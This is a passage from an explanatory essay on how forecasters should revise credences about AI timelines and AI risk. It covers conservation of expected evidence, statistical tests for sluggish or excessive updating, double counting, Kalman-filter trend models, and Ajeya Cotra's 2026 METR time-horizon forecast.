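Carlsmith suggests that new evidence should usually move people towards what they already think is true, as it does in the Macron example. A year without the event does the opposite, because the forecaster thinks the event is more likely than not to happen. In each year that begins without it having happened, the forecaster has a 90% chance of revising towards the view that it won't.

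AGI forecasts with a deadline lose probability in the same way. If a forecaster learns nothing except that AGI hasn't arrived yet, their credence in AGI by 2030 should fall each month. In a report on timelines, Open Philanthropy imagined someone isolated since 1956 who heard each year only how much research effort and computing power had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. It then asked what AGI forecast that person should make in 2021. Each year without AGI is evidence against its arriving soon, although growing investment can be evidence for it.

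If a forecaster's credence in AGI by 2030 has kept rising, the forecaster must therefore have learned something that raised it by more than the passage of time lowered it.

They may have learned, for example, that progress hasn't stalled. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless a researcher finds a way to make it safe, which could happen at any time. Each month without a solution makes this person slightly more worried, and a convincing solution would immediately make them much less worried. A forecaster who thinks AI progress could stall is in a similar position. Suppose they give AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and think that each year has a 10% chance of an obvious stall that would rule it out. If they learn only that no stall has come, their credence rises to 20/0.9, or 22%, after one year and to 27% after three.

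This kind of drift is rational but modest. To go from 20% to 60% just by seeing no stall, the forecaster must have started out thinking a stall was two-thirds likely. Some people, including Todd, had doubts of this kind in early 2025. But someone who always expected the pace to hold can't use its continuation to justify a large rise.

The rule also allows very different amounts of movement. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* considers a credence that starts at 50% and moves up or down one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%, which takes 2,500 steps on average. (For a credence p, the expected sum of the squared moves is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 here, and each one-point step contributes 0.0001.) If the answer becomes clear over ten years, that means four or five steps a week. But a critic in the post's comments describes a forecaster who also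 starts at 50%, with the danger spread evenly over ten years and no warning before it strikes. That forecaster's credence would usually fall by only about a tenth of a point a week. Both forecasters obey the rule, so a long, gradual decline in a forecaster's credence doesn't show that they have been ignoring evidence.

### Mean dates and median dates

Conservation of expected evidence applies to the probability of arrival by any fixed date and to the mean date (the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability), but not to the median dates that people usually quote.

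Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will reach some milestone in 2032, and a 20% chance that current methods will fail and the milestone will take until 2072. The mean date is 2040 and the median is 2032. An experiment will soon show which date is right. Four times in five the mean will move eight years earlier, and one time in five it will move 32 years later, so on average it will stay at 2040. The median will stay at 2032 four times in five and jump to 2072 one time in five, so on average it will move eight years later.

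If the forecaster instead gives 2032 only a 20% chance, the mean is 2064 and the median is 2072. The median after the experiment will average 2064, so the forecaster can expect it to move eight years earlier on average without having made a mistake.

AI timelines usually look more like the first case, with a long tail of late dates that makes the mean later than the median. By the time a forecaster with such a timeline knows the true date, the median will on average have moved later. A long tail is therefore no reason to expect the median to move earlier on average, though it can make the mean move earlier many times in a row. Lewis describes this pattern for skewed quantities in general. An estimate of a young company's future value will usually drop, because most start-ups fail, but occasionally it will rise sharply. A mean date for AGI could similarly move earlier in small steps as evidence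 for current methods accumulates, with a small chance at each step of a large jump later.

The rule still limits medians indirectly. A forecaster whose median is 2036 gives arrival by 2036 a 50% chance, and the rule applies to that probability. The probability could have a 90% chance of rising to 55% and a 10% chance of falling to 5%, since 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 5 = 50. The median would then have a 90% chance of moving earlier. But it can't be certain to move earlier, because the chance of arrival by 2036 would then be certain to rise above 50%, which would break the rule.

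This makes it hard to use published medians to judge drift. When Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder earlier than late 2029, his credence that it would arrive by late 2029 rose above 50%, but the new median doesn't show how far above. Mean dates would be easier to check, but anyone who thinks AI may never reach the milestone doesn't have a mean date. The best record is a set of credences that the milestone will arrive by fixed dates, such as 2030 and 2040, because the rule applies directly to each credence.

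### How far a credence can climb

A rational forecaster can expect their credence to rise, but the chance they give to a large rise is limited. Carlsmith says you should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that your credence will grow x-fold. This follows from the averaging rule. Suppose your credence is p, and you think there is a chance q that it will at some point reach x times p. If you froze it whenever it got there, the average of your possible final credences would be at least q × x × p, because none of the others can be below zero. That average has to equal p, so q can't be more than 1/x.

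Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% should therefore think there is at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. Likewise, a forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance should think there is at most a 1 in 6 chance that their estimate will ever reach 30%.

The bound is most restrictive for very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI risk, once put the risk at one in five million, a figure he later called too generous. A rise from there to only 1% would be a 50,000-fold increase. If seeing an impressive new model would cause that rise, someone with Thorstad's estimate must have given at most a 1 in 50,000 chance to a model that good. If they had thought such a model more likely than not, seeing it should less than double their estimate. The bound also applies to very high estimates,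 so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

The bound allows fairly large rises from more moderate credences. Going from 20% to 60% triples a forecaster's credence, and a rational forecaster can have up to a 1 in 3 chance of doing that, so one such rise is weak evidence of a mistake. A rise from 1% to 60% is much harder to explain as a response to ordinary evidence.

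Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested a case to Carlsmith in which a predictable rise reaches the bound exactly. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance it is big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is 80% × 10%, or 8%.

Your estimate is now 8%. You have an 80% chance of passing the one-mile point without seeing a sign, which would raise your estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign, which would lower it to zero. You can therefore expect to become more worried, even though you think you will probably be fine. Raising your estimate to 10% now would be premature because you may still see the sign. The rise from 8% to 10% is a factor of 1.25, and its probability is 1/1.25, or 80%.

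Many people's views on AI have this structure. They think AGI will probably arrive in the coming decades, and that it would carry a small risk of catastrophe. As AGI looks more certain, their overall risk estimate should rise towards the conditional risk and stop there. In the first section's example, the conditional risk was 10%, so the overall estimate could rise from 5% to 10%. If the estimate reaches 50%, the forecaster must have either learned something about the danger itself or initially set the conditional risk too low.

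Grace's example depends on the traveller being unable to hear how big the waterfall is until it is too late. For AI, this would mean that people learn nothing about whether AGI is dangerous before it arrives. Carlsmith expects at least some clues. If the risk is small, those clues should eventually start to reassure people, and their risk estimates may start to fall before AGI arrives.

### When to move ahead of the evidence

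The advice to update all the way is partly right. A forecaster whose expected future credence is higher than their present one should raise it now, provided they trust the reasoning they expect to use later. They should raise it to the probability-weighted average of the credences they may end up with, which is usually lower than the one they think most likely.

Carlsmith works through an example about GPT-6, which was still hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". You expect to put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is, and at 10% if it isn't. Your credence today should be

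0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Carlsmith worries that people in this position will say 10%, because the model is still distant and doesn't feel real to them yet. Others might allow for the model but guess that seeing an alarming one would only take them to 20%, and so arrive at 18%. They would then jump to 50% on seeing a model they had expected. Someone who follows the slogan literally would go to 50% today and ignore the one in five chance that the model is disappointing. A forecaster at 42% will probably still rise by eight points later, but that much drift is harmless.

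The same calculation applies to people who are waiting for a particular signal. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who puts the risk below 0.1% until the argument for it appears in a leading scientific journal. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise the sceptic's estimate above 1%, that possibility alone should put the current estimate above 0.1%. The sceptic's estimate is therefore already too low, whether or not the paper appears.

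Sometimes the evidence justifies making the full update at once. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* gives the example of someone who believes one specific obstacle prevents AI from becoming dangerous. If researchers remove that obstacle, the person should drop the objection entirely instead of updating a few points at a time. A forecast can also drift because the forecaster counts the same evidence more than once, as a commenter on the post points out, and the forecaster should then move it back.

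A forecaster can also discover that the earlier number was bad. Carlsmith more than doubled his 2021 risk estimate soon after publishing it, and suspects the first figure was wrong. The bound assumes that the forecaster had sensible expectations about what evidence might follow, but someone who produced a number on the spot may have had none. If a sceptic who once said one in five million now finds 20% the most reasonable figure, the size of the jump is a good reason to recheck the argument, but not to settle on 1% for the sake of consistency.

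## Whether forecasters react too little or too much to news

Suppose a forecaster's credence in an event rises from 50% to 60%, then to 69% and 77%, with each step multiplying the odds by 1.5. The forecaster may have reacted too slowly, taking three steps to absorb news that justified 77% at once. They may instead have counted the same evidence more than once, if only the first step rested on anything new. Or they may have made no mistake, if small rises were likely and a rare large fall hasn't come, which is the rational skew described in the previous section. In the first case the forecaster should have moved further at the start, in the second they should go back to 60%, and in the third they should change nothing.

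Telling these cases apart requires a longer record than a single climb. A sound forecaster's estimates must sometimes fall sharply, so they can't climb like this on every question. If a forecaster's estimates do climb every time, we can identify the mistake from the outcomes. If events whose forecasts ended at 77% happen 77% of the time, the forecaster reached the right number too late. If they happen only 60% of the time, the forecaster was right after the first step and then overshot.

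| Cause of the climb | Average next revision after a rise | Events given 69% on the way up happen | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sluggishness | Another rise | 77% of the time | Move further at once |
| Double counting | Another rise | 60% of the time | Move back |
| Rational skew | Zero, because rare falls offset the rises | 69% of the time | Leave the forecast alone |

### Correlated revisions

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus published a test of forecasters' revisions that works before anyone knows the outcomes. It uses questions about fixed events, such as whether AI will reach a milestone by 2030, and checks across many of them whether each revision a forecaster makes is correlated with the one before it. Forecasters know their own last revision, so if it helps to predict the next one, they have left information unused. Revisions tend to continue in the same direction if the correlation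 is positive, while a negative correlation means that forecasters tend to jump too far and then partly reverse.

The correlation also indicates how much further a forecaster who reacts too little should move. If each revision is followed on average by one half as large, a rise of 4 points will be followed on average by rises of 2 points, 1 point and so on, so the forecaster should have moved 8 points at the start.

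When a forecaster's successive updates are positively correlated, the forecaster may be reacting too little to news. But counting the same news twice produces the same correlation, and advice to react more would make a double counter worse. Rational updating can also produce it in a small sample, if the forecaster expects many small falls and a rare large rise. *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating* (Christiano, 2018) describes someone who expects that, if an event is coming, each day has a 1% chance of bringing a clear sign of it. Without a sign, this person's credence falls by half about every 70 days. Anyone who tests only periods without a sign will find dozens of small falls in a row and wrongly conclude that the forecaster is sluggish. To avoid this error, the sample has to include enough questions for some signs to appear.

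### Errors after a revision

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, two macroeconomists, used a regression in 2015 that brings in the outcomes. For each question, subtract the old forecast from the new one to get the revision, and subtract the new forecast from the outcome to get the forecast error. Then fit a line across many questions:

forecast error = a + b × revision.

If b is positive, outcomes tend to fall beyond the revised forecast in the direction of the revision, so the forecasters moved too little. If b is negative, they moved too far. For example, suppose a panel raises its forecast for a benchmark score from 40% to 50%, and the best model scores 55%. The revision was 10 points and the error was 5 points. If that ratio were typical and a were zero, b would be 0.5, and the panel should have moved 15 points. Had the model scored 45%, the error would have been −5 points, and the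 panel should have moved only 5.

The constant a is just as important for AI. Forecasters who predict 10 points too low whatever the news have an a of 10 and a b of zero. They have misjudged the pace of progress. Reacting more strongly to each result won't correct that, and after a disappointing result it would make their next forecast even lower. Most of the misses on MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad were measured by comparing one forecast with one outcome, so they are evidence that forecasters expected too little progress, but not that they revised too slowly.

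The regression can also give opposite results for a group's average forecast and its members' individual forecasts. In 2020 Pedro Bordalo and co-authors ran it on professional forecasts of macroeconomic and financial variables. The average forecast typically underreacted, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko had found, but individual forecasters typically overreacted.

Individual forecasters can overreact to news while their average underreacts, because they know different things. Suppose ten forecasters each learn one of ten separate facts, and each fact justifies a rise of 1 point. Each forecaster overreacts and goes up by 2 points. The average forecast therefore rises by 2 points, although someone who knew all ten facts would raise it by 10. As the facts spread, the average will keep rising, and an outsider who sees only the average will think that each forecaster reacts too slowly. A reader of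 the group's forecast should expect it to keep moving in the same direction, but the forecasters should react less to their own news and learn more of each other's.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. They measure two things. The movement of a credence is the sum of its squared changes. The uncertainty of a credence p is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster,

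expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If the credence goes from p to q in one step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Conservation of expected evidence requires q to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same holds at every later step, and so for the whole sequence.

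Suppose a forecaster's credence climbs from 50% to 80% in ten equal steps. Each step is 0.03, so the movement is 10 × 0.03² = 0.009. Uncertainty falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16, so the movement is a tenth of what the rule leads us to expect. A single jump from 50% to 80% would have produced a movement of 0.09.

The ten-step forecaster didn't necessarily react too little to news. There may have been a small chance at each step of news that would have settled the question against the event and sent the credence to zero. In that case, by conservation of expected evidence, a sound forecaster would have had a 50/80, or 62.5%, chance of getting from 50% to 80% without that news. In the other 37.5% of cases, the credence would have fallen to zero along the way, with a movement of between 0.25 and 0.60. Averaged over all cases, movement and the fall in uncertainty would both be 0.15.

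Augenblick and Rabin prove that this problem is general. However little a single sequence of forecasts moves, it can't show with any reasonable confidence that the forecaster is irrational. Too much movement is easier to detect. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07 by the time the question resolves, and the true 5% threshold is probably nearer 1.31. Even so, exceeding 2.07 would take 52 swings of 20 percentage points, so one person's forecasts can only occasionally show that the person changes their mind too much.

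With many questions, the test can detect both too much and too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement at each step and check whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. As a rule of thumb, they require a total movement of at least 3. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Careless reporting can't easily explain the excess, since the reported numbers would have to scatter over a range of nearly 50 points around what people really believed. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after the researchers removed very rapid price changes.

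The test can't detect an error in a step that starts from exactly 50%, so a forecaster who always went from 50% to 75%, whatever the news, would pass. So would one who ignored half the news but reacted correctly to the rest. The test is also designed for credences, and a mean arrival date alone can swing back and forth by decades without breaking any rule. If the forecaster also reports how wide the distribution is, the expected sum of squared changes in the mean should equal the expected fall in the variance. For example, a standard deviation of 15 years gives a variance of 225, which allows for nine changes of five years before the date becomes certain.

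### Counting other people's conversions

AI forecasters are probably most likely to double-count evidence when they update on each other's views. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* imagines a claim in a technical field that you can't assess yourself. People announce one after another that they now believe it, and you raise your credence a little each time because each announcement is some evidence. But you don't know that they all found the same piece of evidence at different times, so your credence can easily rise above what it would be if you understood that evidence yourself. If you then noticed the trend and jumped ahead to where it seemed to be going, you would move in the wrong direction.

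Suppose five colleagues shorten their timelines in the same month. You treat each shift as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and your credence that AI will automate AI research by 2030 goes from 50% to 88%. You later find that all five had read the same evaluation of a new model. You read it too and judge that it has a likelihood ratio of 2, so your credence should be 67%. You learned from the first colleague's shift that the evaluation existed and was persuasive, and you learned little more from the other four. You learned even less from the later ones if they shifted partly because the earlier ones had.

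Forecasters can avoid double-counting evidence by asking people what changed their minds and counting each underlying result once. If two colleagues have different reasons, such as a benchmark result and experience using the model at work, both reasons deserve some weight. When many people change their minds and nobody gives reasons, it is safer to treat the shift as a single piece of evidence of uncertain strength.

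A long drift can have several causes. Another commenter on the post reports moving their median from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035, mostly through revisions in one direction. They first adopted the views of AI researchers and the Metaculus forecast, then formed their own. They had also given about a 30% chance that the trend behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 would stop, and had seen mathematics as the last major obstacle until the language model Minerva did well at it. Losing the 30% doubt is rational skew, but replacing other people's forecasts with their own is a change of method, and none of the tests above can show whether the new method is better until its forecasts resolve.

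### The same people, two opposite errors

Whether people react too little or too much also depends on what they estimate. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave 279 online participants a series of imaginary firms, each either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with random variation around both. Participants knew all this and how common good firms were. After seeing one month's growth, they estimated the probability that the firm was good. In a separate part of the experiment, they saw the same growth figure and forecast growth for the next month.

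The two answers, the percentage chance that the firm is good and its expected growth next month, should have been the same number. Suppose half the firms are good, good firms grow by 100 a month on average and bad firms by 0, and monthly growth varies around those averages with a standard deviation of 100. If a participant sees growth of 120, that figure is about twice as likely from a good firm as from a bad one, so the probability that the firm is good is 67%. Expected growth next month is then 67% × 100 + 33% × 0, or 67.

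On average, participants should have moved 23.3 points from their starting estimate. They moved 14.3 points when judging the firm and 32.7 when forecasting its growth. They left the estimate unchanged in 30% of answers when judging the firm, and less often when forecasting. In 20% of forecasts, they predicted exactly 100 after good news or 0 after bad, as if they had become certain which kind of firm it was. In another 12%, they repeated the figure they had seen.

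Difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the gap, because showing participants their own estimate of the firm while they made the forecast had little effect. People reacted more strongly when forecasting every time, but they didn't always overreact. When the signal was only "up" or "down", participants moved by 11.0 points when judging the firm and an adjusted 14.2 when forecasting, against a correct 18.7, so they underreacted in both tasks. The overreaction also disappeared on average when the researchers excluded answers that were off the scale or moved in the wrong direction.

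AI forecasters face both tasks. After a strong result, someone might barely raise their credence that progress has become permanently faster, yet still predict that the next model will make another jump as big as the last. The experiment used artificial firms and amateurs, so it can't establish that AI experts do this, although Fan and colleagues found signs of the same shortcuts in professional economic forecasts. Forecasters can check whether their two answers are consistent by calculating the forecast from the credence. If they think there is a 60% chance that progress is on a fast trend, and expect a score of 80% if it is and 50% if it isn't, their forecast should be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. A forecast of 80% would ignore the 40% chance that progress isn't on the fast trend.

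### Small and frequent revisions

The best evidence on real forecasts comes from a four-year geopolitical tournament that collected over 400,000 predictions. *Small steps to accuracy*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, analysed 515 forecasters who worked alone on 481 questions and could revise whenever they liked. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, with a typical revision of 20 percentage points. The most accurate forecasters made smaller, more frequent revisions. Re-entering an old forecast unchanged was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

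Small revisions were mostly a sign that the first forecast had been good. People who made them were already more accurate at the start of a question and had less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than the rest but finished more accurate. To test whether smaller revisions would have helped, the researchers recalculated every sequence of forecasts with revisions up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions made the final forecasts up to 4% worse on the Brier score, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved the score by only 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones.

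By that measure most people underreacted slightly. But the same researchers also applied Augenblick and Rabin's test and found excess movement, mainly among people who made large revisions. Both results can hold for the same forecaster. Suppose someone goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and then to 70%, and the event happens. Including the final step to 100%, the movement is 0.31, more than the starting uncertainty of 0.25. But if every revision had been 30% larger, the last forecast would have been 76%, which is closer to the outcome. This forecaster revises too much and still ends up too cautious, so general advice to react more or to react less wouldn't address the problem.

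An hour of training improved accuracy, and trained forecasters made revisions 12% smaller than untrained ones did. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to combine several sources, but didn't tell them to make small revisions. *Update more slowly!*, a post by an experienced forecaster, similarly blames both underreaction and overreaction on people revising before they have thought about what the evidence means. In the post's example, a woman claims to be psychic and correctly calls three coin flips. She would do that by luck only one time in eight, which seems to favour her claim, but with a trick coin she would do it every time.

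Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea of frequent revision to AI risk in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. His calculation of 2,500 one-point steps, given in the previous section, uses the same equality as Augenblick and Rabin's test. He argues that evidence comes every week, though not in equal steps, and that a well-informed market's estimate would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks. He compares it to the American stock market, where 10% moves happen only a couple of times a decade and so leave room for frequent weekly moves of 1%.

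Lawrence Chan, another AI safety researcher, objected that the number of steps depends almost entirely on their assumed size. With 10-point steps, the same movement would take 25 revisions. The average can also mislead. Starting from a credence of 1%, one-point steps take an average of 99 revisions to reach 0% or 100%, but there is a 50% chance that the first one reaches 0%. He added that similar models had led people to absurd conclusions, such as that election forecasts must be wrong because their changes didn't follow a bell curve.

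Kwa and Chan then agreed that only some reasonable models produce a one-point revision in most weeks, though a capable forecaster will usually learn something before the end. Kwa thinks many small revisions are reasonable when forecasting AI, while Chan is unsure that this applies to most people. Neither recommends aiming for a particular number of revisions.

Kwa also cited Chan for the claim that superforecasters revise by one or two points every week. In the tournament data, they revised less often and by larger amounts, averaging 5.1 forecasts per question, with revisions of 11 points, on questions that typically stayed open for about three months. They still revised more often than other forecasters, and in smaller steps.

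A commenter on Kwa's post noticed that their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe moved by 5 percentage points every one to three weeks, and wondered if that was too much. One such move every two weeks would produce a movement of 0.65 over ten years, well above the 0.25 that someone starting at 50% should expect. That is a reason for suspicion, but it is far below the 2.07 needed to conclude from one forecaster's record that they are irrational.

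### Reputation

Forecasters may also change their minds faster than they change their published numbers. In Christiano's example, in January Bob gave a 75% chance of a recession that summer, but by February he believes 50%. If he keeps saying 75%, he still has an even chance of looking wise in the summer. If he says 50%, he gets little credit for what was good in his first forecast and looks indecisive. People will judge him partly on each forecast, so his best choice is somewhere in between, perhaps 70%. Anyone who sees him go from 75% to 70% should therefore expect further cuts.

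Christiano thinks this mostly happens through an unconscious bias in what reasonable people believe. If he is right, asking forecasters to be honest won't be enough. He also doesn't favour criticising people who revise slowly. Someone who is blamed both for changing a forecast and for changing it too little may decide not to change it at all. Slow revision is also hard to identify in any one case, as his example of the missing sign shows.

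The geopolitical tournament partly addressed this problem by scoring each forecast every day until the forecaster changed it. On the tournament's version of the Brier score, where lower is better, Bob could expect 0.58 for each day he reported 70% while believing 50%, and 0.50 for each day he reported what he believed, so each day of delay worsened his expected score. This works when a question resolves within months. Someone who publishes a timeline for 2040 won't receive a score for many years, but revising it could embarrass them immediately.

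### What this means for AI panels

The tournament's median question lasted 81 days. Panels such as LEAP also forecast AGI over decades, so forecasters get no comparable feedback on those answers, and researchers can't yet run the Coibion and Gorodnichenko regression on them. Researchers can run it on forecasts for the end of each year if the panel forecasts the same quantity at least twice before the result is known. Even then, a dozen AI questions about the same few models aren't a dozen independent cases.

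Nordhaus's test can start sooner because it needs only revisions. Augenblick and Rabin's test can too, and it remains valid when a panel reports only occasionally, but slow questions generate very little movement. If a panel answers 30 long-term questions twice a year and changes each answer by 5 points every time, its movement is 60 × 0.05² = 0.15 a year, so it would take 20 years to reach the recommended total of 3. Changes in who responds would add false movement. If they shifted each reported figure randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, they would add 0.0018 to the average movement per revision, compared with 0.0025 for a real change of 5 points.

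A panel whose published forecast keeps moving towards faster AI may therefore have no members who underreact to news. Its average could be drifting because news reaches members at different times, as in Bordalo's data. Someone relying on the panel would have reason to expect even faster progress than its latest forecast implies only if past revisions had repeatedly fallen short in the same way. Organisers could shorten the delay by having members share their evidence before answering, as long as members don't then count each other's conclusions as further evidence.

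The tournament results don't justify small revisions to AI forecasts in general. The accurate forecasters could make small revisions because they began close to the right answer, and Atanasov and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold where large shifts are common. When forecasting AI's gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters began far from the right answer, so a small revision would have left most of their error uncorrected.

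## What a surprise should change

A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone depends on estimates of how capable AI is now and how fast it is improving. When a result beats the forecast, the forecaster has to decide which estimate to change, if either. If AI is three months further along than the forecaster thought, every milestone comes three months sooner. If it is improving 20% faster than they thought, a milestone two years away comes four months sooner, and one ten years away comes 20 months sooner.

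Second-order updating means revising the estimated speed of progress, or one's own method and rate of learning, as well as the estimate of where AI stands now. If progress has become faster, a forecaster who responds to each earlier-than-expected result by updating only the estimate of where AI stands will keep projecting the old speed and underestimating progress. But a forecaster who raises the estimated speed after every good result will mistake measurement errors for faster progress and predict much shorter timelines.

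### Level, speed and noise

Statisticians handle this problem with a local linear trend model. It suits the time horizon if we count in doublings, because steady exponential growth then becomes a straight line, and a miss of 1 means a factor of two. The model has three equations:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + βₜ + ζₜ

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + ηₜ

Here y is the measured time horizon in period t, μ is the true level, and β is the speed in doublings per period. The other three terms are random. Measurement noise, ε, affects only one measurement. A one-off step, ζ, stays in the level but doesn't grow. A change in speed, η, adds to the level again in every later period. The textbook chapter *The local linear trend model* compares β to the slope of an ordinary regression line, except that β can change over time.

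The forecaster sees only y and has to work out the rest. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which splits each miss between the level and the speed. If v is the measured value minus the forecast value, then

new level = forecast level + K₁ × v

new speed = old speed + K₂ × v.

The two multipliers are the gains:

K₁ = P / (P + N)

K₂ = C / (P + N).

P is the variance of the forecaster's estimate of the level just before the measurement, and N is the variance of the noise. C is the covariance between the forecaster's errors about the level and about the speed. C is normally positive, because if AI has been improving faster than the forecaster thought, it has also got further than the forecaster thought.

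K₁ is the share of the miss that the forecaster should treat as a real difference in where AI stands now. K₂ is how much the estimated speed should rise for each doubling of the miss. Both gains have the noise in the denominator, so when a measurement is noisy, even a large forecasting error should change both estimates very little, as the lecture notes *State Space Models* point out.

The ratio of real change to noise therefore sets the learning rate. The notes plot three simulated series from a simpler model with no speed term, in which the variance of real change is 1/25 of the noise variance, equal to it, and 25 times as large. If we run the filter until the gain settles, K₁ is 18%, 62% and 96%, respectively.

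The next table does the same for the model with speed, but omits one-off steps. Its last column shows how much a result one doubling above expectations changes a forecast for ten periods ahead.

| Typical change in speed, relative to typical noise | K₁ (level) | K₂ (speed) | Change in the ten-period forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.13 | 0.009 | 0.2 doublings |
| 1/10 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 1.2 doublings |
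| 1 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 5.6 doublings |

In the middle row, the forecaster raises the estimated speed by only 0.08 doublings per period. Over ten periods that adds 0.8 doublings, which together with the change in level moves the forecast by more than the original miss. Small differences in estimated speed add up in this way, so two careful people can agree about the latest model and still disagree widely about 2030.

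Nobody knows which row of the table is right for AI, but past measurements give some evidence. Noise makes a series zigzag, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. In the model with no speed term, the covariance between one change and the next is exactly minus the noise variance, so a forecaster can estimate the noise from that covariance. The estimate requires a fairly long series, and METR has only a few measurements a year of models that set a new record.

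Even a well-tuned filter will make a run of errors after the speed changes. If the speed rises once and stays there, a forecaster using the gains in the middle row will have corrected about half of the error in the speed estimate after four measurements and 90% after eight. Without noise, more than a dozen measurements in a row would exceed the forecast. Economists faced a similar problem when the long-run growth rate of American productivity shifted in the 1970s and again in the 1990s. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, found that such shifts are hard to distinguish from temporary fluctuations as they happen, and that a simple rule based on a Kalman filter describes how economists revised their forecasts.

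Measurements can stop, as they nearly did for time horizons once the best models passed 16 hours. With no new data, both gains are zero, so the forecaster keeps the old estimates, projects them forward and becomes less certain every period. *State Space Models* shows the danger of this by deleting several decades from yearly records of the Nile's flow. A dam was built in 1898, during one of the gaps, and according to the notes, a forecast carried across a break like that can be badly wrong.

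### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. According to Planned Obsolescence, her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and around 40 hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up recently. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

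To see how large the miss was, draw her forecast as a steady path from 5 hours at the release of Opus 4.5 to 24 hours at the end of 2026, about 13.3 months later. That requires a doubling every 5.9 months. After 2.5 months the path reaches

5 × 2^(2.5/5.9) = 6.7 hours,

so the February estimate was 1.8 times as high as her path implied. About 10.8 months of the year remained, and the forecast for the end of it depends on how she read the miss.

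| Reading of the February estimate | Starting point | Doubling time | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | 6.7 hours | 5.9 months | 24 hours |
| One-off step | 12 hours | 5.9 months | 43 hours |
| Faster trend | 12 hours | 4 months | 78 hours |
| Cotra's new guess | 12 hours | about 3.5 months | over 100 hours |
| Growth between the two models continues | 12 hours | 2 months | over 500 hours |

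The last row shows the result of extending a line through the two newest points. Cotra didn't do that. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she wrote that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR's tasks include few very long ones, and METR has often guessed rather than measured how long those take a human. The estimate's confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, also includes the 6.7 hours on her original path.

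The Kalman filter gives a rough idea of how much the February figure alone should have changed her estimates. If her January range came entirely from uncertainty about speed, it would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.063 doublings a month, or a range of roughly one doubling every four to nine months. METR's interval corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings, and the miss was 0.84 doublings. K₂ is then only 0.011, so her estimate of the speed rises from 0.170 to 0.180 doublings a month, and her forecast for the end of the year rises from 24 hours to 26.

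That result doesn't depend much on the details. METR's interval extends further above 12 hours than below it, and using only the shorter side to estimate the noise gives 29 hours. Doubling her uncertainty about speed, with the original noise, gives 33 hours. A more precise measurement would have changed the result much more: if METR's interval had run from about 9 to 16 hours, the same calculation would have given 79 hours. But a miss that large would then have had only about a 1 in 2,000 chance under her January forecast, which would be a reason to doubt the forecast's whole range, not just to move the estimate within it.

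So the step from 24 hours to over 100 needed other evidence. Cotra notes that METR had 19 software tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR's 12-hour estimate is already based on these tasks, so the count helps to show that the estimate isn't a fluke, but a forecaster who updated fully on both would count the same successes twice. Her other examples add more information. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, and had done so better than most people expected. But she considers such precisely specified projects easier for AI than METR's tasks, and thinks agents already had a horizon of over 100 hours on these projects.

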